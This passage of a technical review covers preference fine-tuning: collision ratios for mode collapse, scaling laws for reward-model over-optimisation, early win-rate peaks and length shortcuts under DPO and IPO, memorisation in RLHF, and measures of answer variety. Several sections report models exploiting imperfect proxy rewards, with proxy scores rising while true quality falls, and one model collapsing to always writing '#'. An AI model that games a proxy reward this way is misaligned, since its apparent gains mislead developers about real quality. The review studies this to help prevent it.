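Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure that difference by how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. The collision probability C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. If t is the target distribution and p the model's, the collision ratio is

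R = C(p) / C(t)

A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. A 60/40 split has a collision probability of 0.52 and a 98/2 split has 0.96, so a model that turns 60/40 into 98/2 has a ratio of about 1.8. Long outputs almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues use average similarity for them instead of exact matches.

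If a developer repeats the training many times, each time on a fresh sample of examples, the average ratio splits into three parts:

average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(t)

Variance measures how much the trained models differ from one another. Bias, b, is the models' average probability for an answer minus the target's, and squared bias is the sum of b² over all answers. Variance and squared bias can't be negative, so both add to repetition. Alignment is twice the sum of t × b over all answers. It is positive when the models give extra probability to answers that are already common in the target, and negative when they give those answers too little.

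A model that copies the proportions in n answers drawn from a 60/40 source is right on average, so only the variance term remains. Its average ratio is 1 + 0.92/n, which is 1.92 with one example, 1.09 with ten and 1.01 with a hundred. A model that always splits its answers 50/50 has a squared bias of 0.02 but an alignment of −0.04, so its ratio is 0.96. Scarce data can therefore make a model too repetitive or too varied.

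Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

|C(p) − C(t)| ≤ √KL(t ‖ p)

A model close enough to its target must have nearly the right variety. This limit on the difference in variety is most useful for short answers, because the model's divergence from the target adds up over every token (a word or part of a word), and the limit is uninformative once the total reaches 1. For a 200-token response, the average divergence would have to stay below 0.005 per token for the limit to be informative.

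Their first experiment used two artificial languages with known probabilities, so they could calculate every part of the split. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one language, the models started from random weights and were too varied at the smallest sizes and too repetitive at most of the others. In the other, the models started with a strong preference for 32 common tokens, and with 500 training sequences the average collision ratio was about 4.5. Alignment never accounted for more than 31% of the excess repetition there, so variance and squared bias caused most of it.

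In the second experiment, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on human answers to three large opinion surveys. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each example was one respondent's answer to one question. Three of the models began with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began at about 1 on the US General Social Survey, rose to 2.2 after training on a small number of examples, and returned to about 1 with more. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the human level. The improvement also held for respondents whose answers were not in the training data.

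In the third experiment, they fine-tuned the same models on human-written solutions to coding problems and compared the structure of the results. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models too varied and two too repetitive. Training on the full dataset moved all four closer to 1.

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target distribution, so they don't show that more preference pairs would restore variety. More pairs bring a model closer to the preference objective's optimum, which can be much narrower than the range of answers people would choose or write.

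### Telling the two causes apart

Skobelev and colleagues separate the two causes with a simple identity. Here "optimum" means the best model under the preference objective:

C(trained) − C(target) = [C(trained) − C(optimum)] + [C(optimum) − C(target)]

The first bracket contains errors from limited data, limited networks and imperfect training. The second contains the narrowing that the objective itself favours. The paper presents this as a way of accounting for the gap and doesn't measure either part in preference training.

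In the 60/40 example, the sizes of the two parts depend on β. Suppose a developer has one label, in favour of A, and runs DPO to its limit, so that the model always gives A. Its collision probability is 1, which is 0.48 above the target's. At β = 1 the optimum is the 60/40 target, so enough labels would remove the whole gap. At β = 0.1 the optimum has a collision probability of 0.97, so even unlimited labels would remove only 0.03 of the 0.48. More labels also can't correct a bias that annotators share, such as a taste for familiar text, because a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce it.

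A direct test would train the same starting model on, say, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 pairs with the same β, and measure per-prompt variety each time. All the pairs should come from the same mix of prompts and annotators, and every run should have the same number of training steps, since a larger dataset otherwise means longer training. The runs also have to be long enough, because a model stopped early may still be more varied than its optimum, and further training would then narrow it whatever the dataset size. Collapse caused by scarce data should shrink as pairs are added, while collapse caused by the objective should remain at the largest size and change only when the developer changes β, the reference model or the objective.

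## Simulated labellers: how gains depend on the number of comparisons

Measuring how quality depends on the number of pairs takes many training runs and a huge number of judgements. Few research groups can afford that many human judgements, so researchers often use a large reward model, the gold model, in place of annotators and treat its score as true quality. The gold model labels pairs of outputs, and the researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then search for outputs that score well on the proxy and score those outputs with the gold model, which lets them see over-optimisation directly.

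Much of this work uses best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but still moves the answers away from the reference model. The standard formula for the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Raising n therefore optimises harder against the proxy without training the model.

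### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always choosing the output it had scored higher, and Gao et al. kept 10% of the pairs for testing.

One of their prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times as high, but its gold score was −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n sampling rises and falls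 as

gain = d(u − v·d)

where u and v are constants fitted to the data. The gain grows roughly in proportion to d at first, peaks at d = u/(2v), and then declines. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Below about 2,000, proxies of every size had a loss on held-out pairs close to 0.693, the loss from guessing, and choosing outputs with them barely raised the gold score. Above 2,000, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But larger proxies didn't need many fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI, where they worked, and may be peculiar to their setup. They found no simple formula linking u and v to the amount of data.

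### New comparisons against repeated passes

A model trained on a small dataset takes few training steps, so the threshold might reflect too little training rather than too little information. Gao and colleagues tested this by training proxies for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and for one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps.

| Training data | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
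| Guessing | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The extra passes did not change the gold score, but the extra comparisons raised it substantially. The researchers deliberately chose dataset sizes on either side of the threshold, so the advantage of new data may be smaller at other sizes.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar benefit from more comparisons. They ran four rounds of training and had a gold model label new outputs for 1,000 prompts in each round. Training the proxy on all the labels collected so far did much better than training it on only the latest round, or on a sample from all rounds that kept the dataset at its original size. That sample also mixed old and new outputs, which suggests that the number of comparisons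 made the difference. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth round.

Repeated passes can also do harm. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's experience that a reward model's loss on held-out pairs can start rising after a single pass. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, reports heavy memorisation and a collapse in performance on the second pass, although its developers had more than 4 million examples. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues made five passes over data from 46,000 prompts, and their proxies still ranked 60–75% of held-out pairs correctly. It isn't clear why the results differ so much.

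Held-out loss may not be a good guide to which proxies are robust to optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. But when Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest held-out loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were.

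### Gains that grow with the square root of a logarithm

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for the effect of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

In this argument, the reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When n is large, the highest of n draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Picking the best of n results in a KL divergence of roughly log n, so if the divergence is limited to K, the gain is at most σ√(2K).

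The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and their labels carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, then on average at most 2pM of the compared responses are candidates, and the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even when the labels are noisy.

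Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 responses to each, and split the responses into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained each proxy for a single pass on different numbers of comparisons, from 600 to the full 300,000. For testing, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

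For the smallest proxy, they fitted four curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the results at ten dataset sizes. R² is the share of the variation in those results that a curve accounts for. The last column below depends only on the shape of each curve, not on the values of a and b.

| f(M) | R² | Share of the rise from 600 to 300,000 comparisons that comes by 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 29% |
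| log M | 0.990 | 26% |
| √M | 0.803 | 6% |
| M | 0.571 | 1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, though R² for the largest was lower, at 0.972. The choice between the two curves hardly matters for a developer with little data, since under either one the first few thousand comparisons supply more than a quarter of the total rise.

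Without the constants, the formula implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 25%, because √(log 300,000) is 1.25 times √(log 3,000). This figure is only illustrative. The proportional rise is larger if the fitted curve's intercept, a, is negative. It also depends on the fraction p. If only 1% of responses suit a typical prompt, the same increase in data raises the ceiling by roughly 50%.

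To test noisy labels, Aouad and colleagues sampled each label according to its Bradley–Terry probability, which reversed 33.6% of them. Gains still grew slowly and smoothly, but the fits were looser. For the smallest proxy, log M now fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noise has to average out before the predicted shape appears clearly, which would make the formula least reliable for small, noisy datasets.

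The law also held when reweighting the 8,192 responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, replaced best-of-n sampling. But the theory doesn't fully explain why the law held. Each response in the experiments appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, as the theory assumes, every winner would look equally good, and the gain could never exceed 0.56σ however many pairs there were. The test responses were also new, so the proxies must have learned features that good responses share. The theory represents this generalisation only through p.

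### How far the data let a model move

A KL budget K much smaller than log(pM) leaves possible gains unused. If K is much larger, the extra movement can't bring real gains and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with log(pM).

Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would then raise the budget by log 100, or 4.6, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about 100 times as many responses. The set of comparisons in their proof justifies only half that increase, or about ten times as many responses. A developer with a small dataset should therefore stop much sooner than one with a large dataset, but the theory can't give an exact stopping point because nobody knows p.

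The experiments don't settle how far to optimise either. The fits concern the height of the peak rather than the KL divergence at which it occurred. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak using the gold score, which a developer working with human labels doesn't have. The developer would need fresh human judgements to see when quality stops improving.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs suggest that a developer could enforce such a budget with either a KL penalty or early stopping. Changing the penalty changed how far the model moved, but not the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty raised the proxy score at that divergence, so it widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Coste and colleagues found that, with a quarter of the labels flipped, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation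 but lowered the final gold score considerably.

A KL budget set for one method doesn't apply to another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to reward.

### A threshold or a smooth curve

A threshold near 2,000 comparisons is hard to reconcile with smooth growth from 600. Aouad and colleagues spaced their ten amounts of data evenly on the √(log M) scale, so about three of them were at or below 2,000. If gains had been flat up to 2,000 and had then followed the formula perfectly, R² would have been about 0.96 instead of 0.992. Their smallest proxy therefore probably improved before 2,000 comparisons. A flat stretch ending near 1,000 would have left R² at about 0.99, so these fits don't rule out a lower threshold.

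Better starting models may account for some of the difference. Gao and colleagues built their proxies on GPT-3 models, while the Qwen3 models are several years newer and may need fewer examples to identify good answers. The measures also differ. Gao and colleagues measured held-out loss and the gold score at a fixed n of 1,000. That score can fall below the starting level if the proxy is poor. Aouad and colleagues took the best result over all n, including n = 1, so their gain cannot be negative.

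The lowest point on the newer curve, at 600 comparisons, is also unusual. Each prompt has 300 comparisons, so this point covers only two prompts and a single training update. At 3,000 comparisons, the proxy has been trained on ten prompts over five updates. Adding data therefore also meant adding prompts and training steps, and we can't tell from the curve which of the three produced the gains. Gao and colleagues' test with four passes suggests that steps alone do little, at least for their models.

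The number of prompts probably matters. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for chat, mathematics and programming, and found that adding prompts improved the models more than adding responses to existing prompts. A developer with 3,000 comparisons usually has far more than ten prompts, so the curve may understate what a small dataset spread across many prompts can do.

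The amount of data needed also depends on how the developer uses it. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 labels and used it to label other pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Models trained by DPO on the probe's labels did better than models trained on 1,000 of the original labels, but worse than models trained on 2,500. The probe evidently extracted more useful information from 500 labels than DPO did from 1,000. One family of reward models began to learn at 2,000 comparisons, but this result suggests that 2,000 is not a general minimum.

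### Where a gold model differs from people

Unlike people, a gold model gives the same answer every time. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by training models on three sets of labels. One set came from human crowdworkers, one from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt, and one from a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices were reversed at random a quarter of the time.

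GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%), but its labels varied much less than people's. As optimisation continued, quality rose and then fell with human labels and with the varied pool, but it didn't fall with GPT-4's labels. With GPT-4's labels, choosing the best of 1,024 responses also looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the results with human labels. A simulated labeller can therefore match people's average choices and still make heavy optimisation look safer than it is.

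Coste and colleagues likewise had trouble seeing over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling until they flipped a quarter of the labels. But Gao and colleagues observed it with noise-free labels, using proxy models far smaller than the gold model.

Random errors make a simulation more realistic but don't reproduce biases that annotators share, such as a preference for long answers. If the gold model has such a bias, the bias becomes part of the simulation's definition of quality, and a proxy that learns it appears to have succeeded. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. A single gold model also can't represent disagreement between groups of annotators, so these curves can't show how many people should supply the labels.

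Neither scaling study measured the variety of responses. Both scored a model by its average gold reward, so a model that always gave the same excellent answer to a prompt would do well. Best-of-n sampling raises the score by discarding all but one of the responses, and a KL budget that grows with the data lets a developer discard more of them. In this design, a developer with a larger dataset therefore scores best by concentrating on fewer answers.

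## Training experiments on text models: early peaks, reliance on length and memorised examples

Over-optimisation occurs with simulated labellers and also when language models train directly on people's choices. It can begin before a model has seen any pair twice, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't fully explain it.

### A peak within the first pass

The main evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used 92,000 human-labelled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts to train Pythia, an open family of language models, at three sizes: 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size for one pass over the data, with three losses and seven values of β. Two of the losses were DPO and IPO. The third, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), is zero whenever the margin multiplied by β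 is at least 1. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with summaries from the dataset.

With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference model. A low β allows a model to move far from the reference, and most low-β runs peaked about a quarter of the way through the pass. Their win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest at a given β, and its win rate began to fall almost at once.

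IPO kept models closer to the reference model than DPO and SLiC did, and their performance was less prone to decline. At 6.9 billion parameters, it hardly declined at all. DPO and SLiC performed alike, although SLiC's loss, like IPO's, stops falling at a finite margin. IPO may have behaved differently from SLiC because its loss rises again when the margin exceeds that point, whereas SLiC's stays at zero.

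The position of any single peak is approximate, because a win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points and each run had only a few checkpoints. The pattern across many runs is better evidence than any one peak. It also appeared when DPO and SLiC were used to train Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's human-labelled chat data.

A quarter of a pass doesn't work as a stopping rule for small datasets. In this experiment it was 23,000 pairs, or about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate had reached its full value only 30 updates earlier. A developer with 3,000 pairs would need nearly eight passes to make as many updates, so memorisation could harm the model before over-optimisation did.

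The usual training statistics wouldn't have revealed the peak. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly had little or no relation to the win rate, even on held-out posts. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more useful. A fall in the probability of the preferred summaries didn't reveal the peak either, because the win rate improved early in that fall and worsened only later.

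Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also trained a small network to choose paths through an artificial branching tree, using only one preference pair to exaggerate the shortage of labels. With all three losses, the network shifted much of its probability to a few paths outside the preference data. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as expected when many solutions fit one pair equally well.

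### Length as a shortcut

Human preference data often favours longer answers, and length is much easier to learn than whatever makes a summary good. To measure how far models relied on it, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had each trained model summarise held-out posts, then fitted a straight line to the results:

log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] = γ · |y| + ε

Here |y| is the length of the summary, γ is the slope and ε is the part that length doesn't explain. The left side is DPO's implicit reward divided by β, apart from a constant for each prompt. They fitted a separate line for each model size and checkpoint and recorded R², the share of the variation in the left side that length accounts for. If R² were 1, the implicit reward for a given prompt would depend only on length.

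R² was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it was higher when the KL budget was tighter. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on simple features when its capacity is limited, either by its size or by how far it may move. This complicates the advice to use a smaller KL budget when there are few comparisons. A tight budget limits the damage, but length may account for much of the change it still allows.

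However, part of the correlation is automatic. A summary's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and on the model's own outputs it averages to the KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer summaries therefore tend to have higher log-ratios even in a model with no preference for length. This could explain some of the gap between model sizes, since the smallest model also moved furthest from the reference model. It explains the effect of the budget poorly, because the automatic correlation should weaken as a model moves less.

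Models can also learn shortcuts other than length. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed how the win rate varied with KL divergence but didn't remove the decline in win rate. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) describe what looks like reliance on both length and style in models that answer questions about images. They compared an existing preference dataset, POVID, with their own, VaPR. The two answers in a pair differ in length by an average of 16 tokens in POVID and 3 in VaPR, and their wording differs far more in POVID. A model trained on POVID soon ranked every training pair correctly, while accuracy on VaPR rose gradually. The researchers suspect that the POVID model learned to recognise length and style. Language models wrote the rejected answers in both datasets, so neither records people's choices between two outputs.

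Comparing training accuracy with held-out accuracy may not expose such a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on held-out pairs from the same source. To detect it, a developer would have to read the model's outputs or test the model on pairs whose two answers match in length and style.

### Memorised examples

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could reproduce their preference training data almost word for word. They measured counterfactual memorisation, which compares a model trained on an example with one that wasn't, because a model can sometimes guess a line of code it hasn't memorised.

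They split each example into a prompt and a target and had both models complete the prompt, always taking the most probable next token. An example counts as memorised if the first model's completion nearly matches the target and the second model's doesn't. Two texts nearly match if changing at most a tenth of the text would make them identical. They used a fixed comparison model that had seen none of the examples, because training a separate one for each example would take too much computation. They also left out targets shorter than ten tokens and targets that closely resembled something in the prompt.

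Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the 6,554 Python examples, and the researchers assigned the labels by rule. The first set has 3,562 examples, each with a random line of code as its target and a positive label. Each of the 2,992 examples in the second set opens a file. In about half of them, the researchers used one of 100 invented file paths resembling personal data. They labelled those examples as good and the rest as bad.

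| Training method | Memorised, random lines | Memorised, file paths |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, 2 billion parameters | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, 7 billion parameters | 19.5% | 0.6% |

On the random lines, IPO led to about 20 times as much memorisation as the reward-model route, and slightly more than supervised fine-tuning. A likely reason is that IPO's loss includes the probability of the preferred text itself, while a reward model passes on only a score. IPO's finite margin evidently didn't prevent memorisation. But on the file paths the IPO models memorised almost nothing, even though supervised fine-tuning reproduced half of them. It isn't clear why, so the 18–20% figure may not be typical of direct training.

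The comparison between routes also isn't exact. The IPO runs used Google's Gemma models and trained on these examples alone. The reinforcement-learning runs used the slightly smaller Gemini Nano, and their reward model had also trained on a large amount of other Python code. The extra code can't fully explain the difference, because Pappu and colleagues found no memorised paths when they trained a reward model on the second set alone.

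Low memorisation didn't guarantee a useful model. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty coefficient lowered to 0.005 led to complete mode collapse. The model produced no memorised text, but it always wrote "#", which begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the first set, and every target there had a positive label, so the reward model had probably learned to score comments highly.

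A strong penalty has a different drawback because it preserves what the model memorised earlier. One model reproduced the file paths in 54.8% of completions after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left that rate unchanged with a penalty coefficient of 0.5, but cut it to 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005.

### When perfect training accuracy does no visible harm

The best-known counterexample is *Zephyr* (2023), which describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO on roughly 60,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. After one pass through the data, the model ranked every training pair correctly, which its developers took as a sign of strong overfitting. Yet *Zephyr* reports no harm to performance on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, two tests of chat answers, and the strongest version was trained for three passes.

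When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, repeated the recipe with LoRA, the resulting model, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, ranked 74.2% of new evaluation pairs correctly. The average implicit reward was −0.86 for preferred answers and −1.53 for rejected ones, so both kinds of answer had become less probable, as often happens with DPO.

Later experiments with repeated passes gave mixed results. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) used DPO on model-written conversations to teach a chatbot to avoid a forbidden topic. The chatbot's success rate rose from 65.6% before training to 80.2% after one pass, 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three. The researchers suggest that their high β of 0.5 may explain why the later passes changed so little.

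*3D-Properties* (2024) compared DPO with reward-model training on the same data, using a model with 33 billion parameters. DPO's accuracy fluctuated more, and its improvement slowed sharply after the second pass through the data. The researchers call this overfitting, but a fall in accuracy would be stronger evidence. Pipano and colleagues did find that their DPO model's summaries got worse with repeated passes, at a β of only 0.01.

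These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate accuracy from how far the model has moved from its starting point. Accuracy measures only whether each margin has the right sign. Suppose β is 0.1 and every training pair has a log-ratio margin of 1. The model ranks every pair correctly, but its loss is 0.644, only slightly below the 0.693 it would get by guessing, and it may have moved very little. If every margin were 50, accuracy would be the same, but the model would have changed a great deal.

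Loss and accuracy can also diverge on new data. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used supervised training to teach the small model GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. They made 40 passes over about 2,830 examples. The training loss fell to 0.033, but the held-out loss was 0.770, which is worse than the loss from guessing. The model still got 78.7% of held-out questions right. A minority of very confident mistakes can raise the average loss even when most answers are correct.

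Supervised fine-tuning for reasoning shows a similar pattern in generated answers. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models almost completely memorised their training examples after 16 passes, whether they had 200 examples or 3,200. Held-out loss indicated overfitting, but scores on reasoning tests kept improving.

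Training settings seem to determine when harm appears. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), 16 passes over the data did no damage when the learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and decayed. A constant rate of 10⁻⁴ lowered scores on most tests, including those in mathematics, the subject of the training. The experiments show that memorisation and improvement can coexist, but they may not under DPO, because neither experiment used preference pairs.

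Zephyr and the Pythia models had the same peak learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it doesn't explain why they behaved differently. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, because Zephyr went through more passes and more updates. *Zephyr* gives a β of 0.1, whereas the Pythia models declined most clearly at low values of β. Zephyr also had a stronger starting model, and its learning rate decayed.

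The labels may matter too. GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's training pairs and also scores the answers on both benchmarks, so memorising its preferences carries less risk than memorising the choices of a few inconsistent people. Dubois and colleagues found that heavy optimisation lowered quality with human labels but not with GPT-4 labels. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The benchmarks score one answer per prompt, so a loss of variety among answers to the same prompt wouldn't affect the scores.

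### More pairs, more prompts or more kinds of preference

Several newer experiments varied the size or make-up of the training set. None used people's choices between two outputs, so they provide more evidence about coverage than about human disagreement.

The smallest experiment is Feng and Yang's second, in which GPT-2 continued Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. The preferred continuation was Shakespeare's, and the rejected one was the model's. The score, from 0 to 100, measures overlap with the original in short sequences of characters. With 65 pairs, one per sonnet, DPO raised the score by 0.28. With five rejected continuations for each of the same sonnets, making 325 pairs, the best score came before DPO began, so DPO gave no gain.

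Feng and Yang think the failure came from repeating the same prompts, which trained the model too heavily on a narrow set. The number of updates doesn't obviously explain the failure, although the larger set needs more per pass. The run with 65 pairs peaked after about 36 updates, and the run with 325 pairs had made only 41 by the end of its first pass.

The evidence is weak, though. The gain of 0.28 is no larger than the standard deviation between repeated samplings from one model. The paper's DPO loss also omits the reference model, which normally keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The result is consistent with the finding from reward models that new prompts help more than extra responses to old ones, but it can't establish that by itself.

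Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, instead varied the kind of preference, covering risk, competition, patience and intuition. GPT-4o wrote everyday dilemmas and labelled each option, for instance as risky or cautious. People checked 200 of the dilemmas and agreed with more than 98% of the labels. Training on 1,000 examples of one kind gave the highest accuracy on that kind but carried over poorly to the others. A mixed set of 1,000 gave similar average accuracy, spread more evenly across the four kinds, and a mixed set of 4,000 did better still. The paper describes these sizes as examples per kind, but the dataset has only 4,652 entries, so they are probably totals.

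The method in that comparison was a form of supervised fine-tuning that trains on opposing preferences together. Its accuracy began to level off after about 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues also ran DPO on the dilemmas, and training on only one side of a preference made the model worse at following the opposite side. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose a suitable option 48% of the time when told to follow one side, and 64% of the time for the opposite side. DPO on the first side alone changed these figures to 75% and 45%. DPO with examples of both sides raised the original figures to 78% and 74%.

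Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, had a similar result when they used DPO to train a model to resist misleading arguments. Training only on pairs that rewarded resistance didn't improve both resistance and openness to valid corrections, but adding pairs that rewarded accepting corrections improved both. GPT-4o-mini generated the preferred replies.

Wadhawan and colleagues tested the widest range of dataset sizes, training vision-language models on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 VaPR pairs. The preferred answers came from an existing training set, and GPT-4o wrote each rejected answer by inserting an error into the preferred one. The older LLaVA-1.5 models gained substantially from 3,000 pairs and progressively less from additional ones. The newer Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models gained little from 3,000 pairs and benefited more from the larger sets. With all 30,000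 pairs, the average improvement over ten benchmarks was 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on the starting model, and a better model may need more pairs to improve at all.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same 30,000 preferred answers made the models worse. On NaturalBench, a set of deliberately difficult questions about images, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 32.0 before training, 23.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 32.8 after DPO. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning overfitted the small dataset. But the preferred answers came from the training set of the older LLaVA models, so the newer model may instead have learned to imitate weaker answers, in which case more such answers wouldn't have helped.

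## Measurements of variety in text models before and after training

To measure per-prompt variety, researchers sample multiple answers to each prompt from a model before and after a stage of training and compare the two sets. In most of these comparisons, answers become more alike in meaning after post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on general text. Studies disagree on which stage causes most of the narrowing and on whether anything useful is lost, partly because they measure variety differently.

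### What each measure counts

The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. Long texts repeat more sequences by chance than short ones do, so Kirk and colleagues used a corrected score that later studies have kept:

U / (V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

T is the total number of sequences in a set of answers, U is the number of different ones and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different sequences that random draws would produce on average. The score depends only on wording, so swapping in synonyms raises it.

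To compare meanings, researchers use a model that converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They measure variety as the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of answers to the same prompt. This average is 0 when all the answers match and about 1 when they are unrelated.

Sets of answers with very different amounts of variety can have the same average distance. If a model answers a prompt with eight copies of one story and eight copies of an unrelated one, the average distance is 0.53. Sixteen different stories that all resemble one another to the same moderate degree can also average 0.53. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers from the similarity of every pair, is 2 for the first set and 7.7 for the second. It is calculated from the same embeddings as the average distance, so errors in the embeddings affect both measures.

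Another approach is to have a human or machine judge group answers that amount to the same thing, then count the groups. The benchmark NoveltyBench does this with a trained classifier, but Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, note that the classifier is only 79% accurate. They instead give a base language model all the answers but one and measure how well it predicts the remaining answer. If the prediction is easy, the set is repetitive. They also multiply the score by a term for plausibility, because random characters would otherwise score as extremely varied.

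They tested this measure on sets of short texts that crowdworkers had written to be either varied or repetitive. On the part of the data where it did best, it distinguished the two kinds with 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for sentence embeddings.

Embeddings do much worse on mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether the two correct solutions in each of 80 pairs used the same approach. Solutions to the same problem share most of their text whatever the approach, so light rewording was enough to make two solutions with the same approach differ more than two with different approaches, both in word sequences and in embeddings.

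Lee and colleagues tested three reinforcement-learning methods meant to preserve variety by rewarding differences in wording, equations or embeddings. They used GPT-5.2 to group solutions by approach, after checking that it agreed with human labels 85% of the time. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 16 correct solutions covered an average of 1.96 approaches before training, 1.76 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and between 1.51 and 1.57 after the three methods. Results for a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

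### Summaries and instructions in 2023

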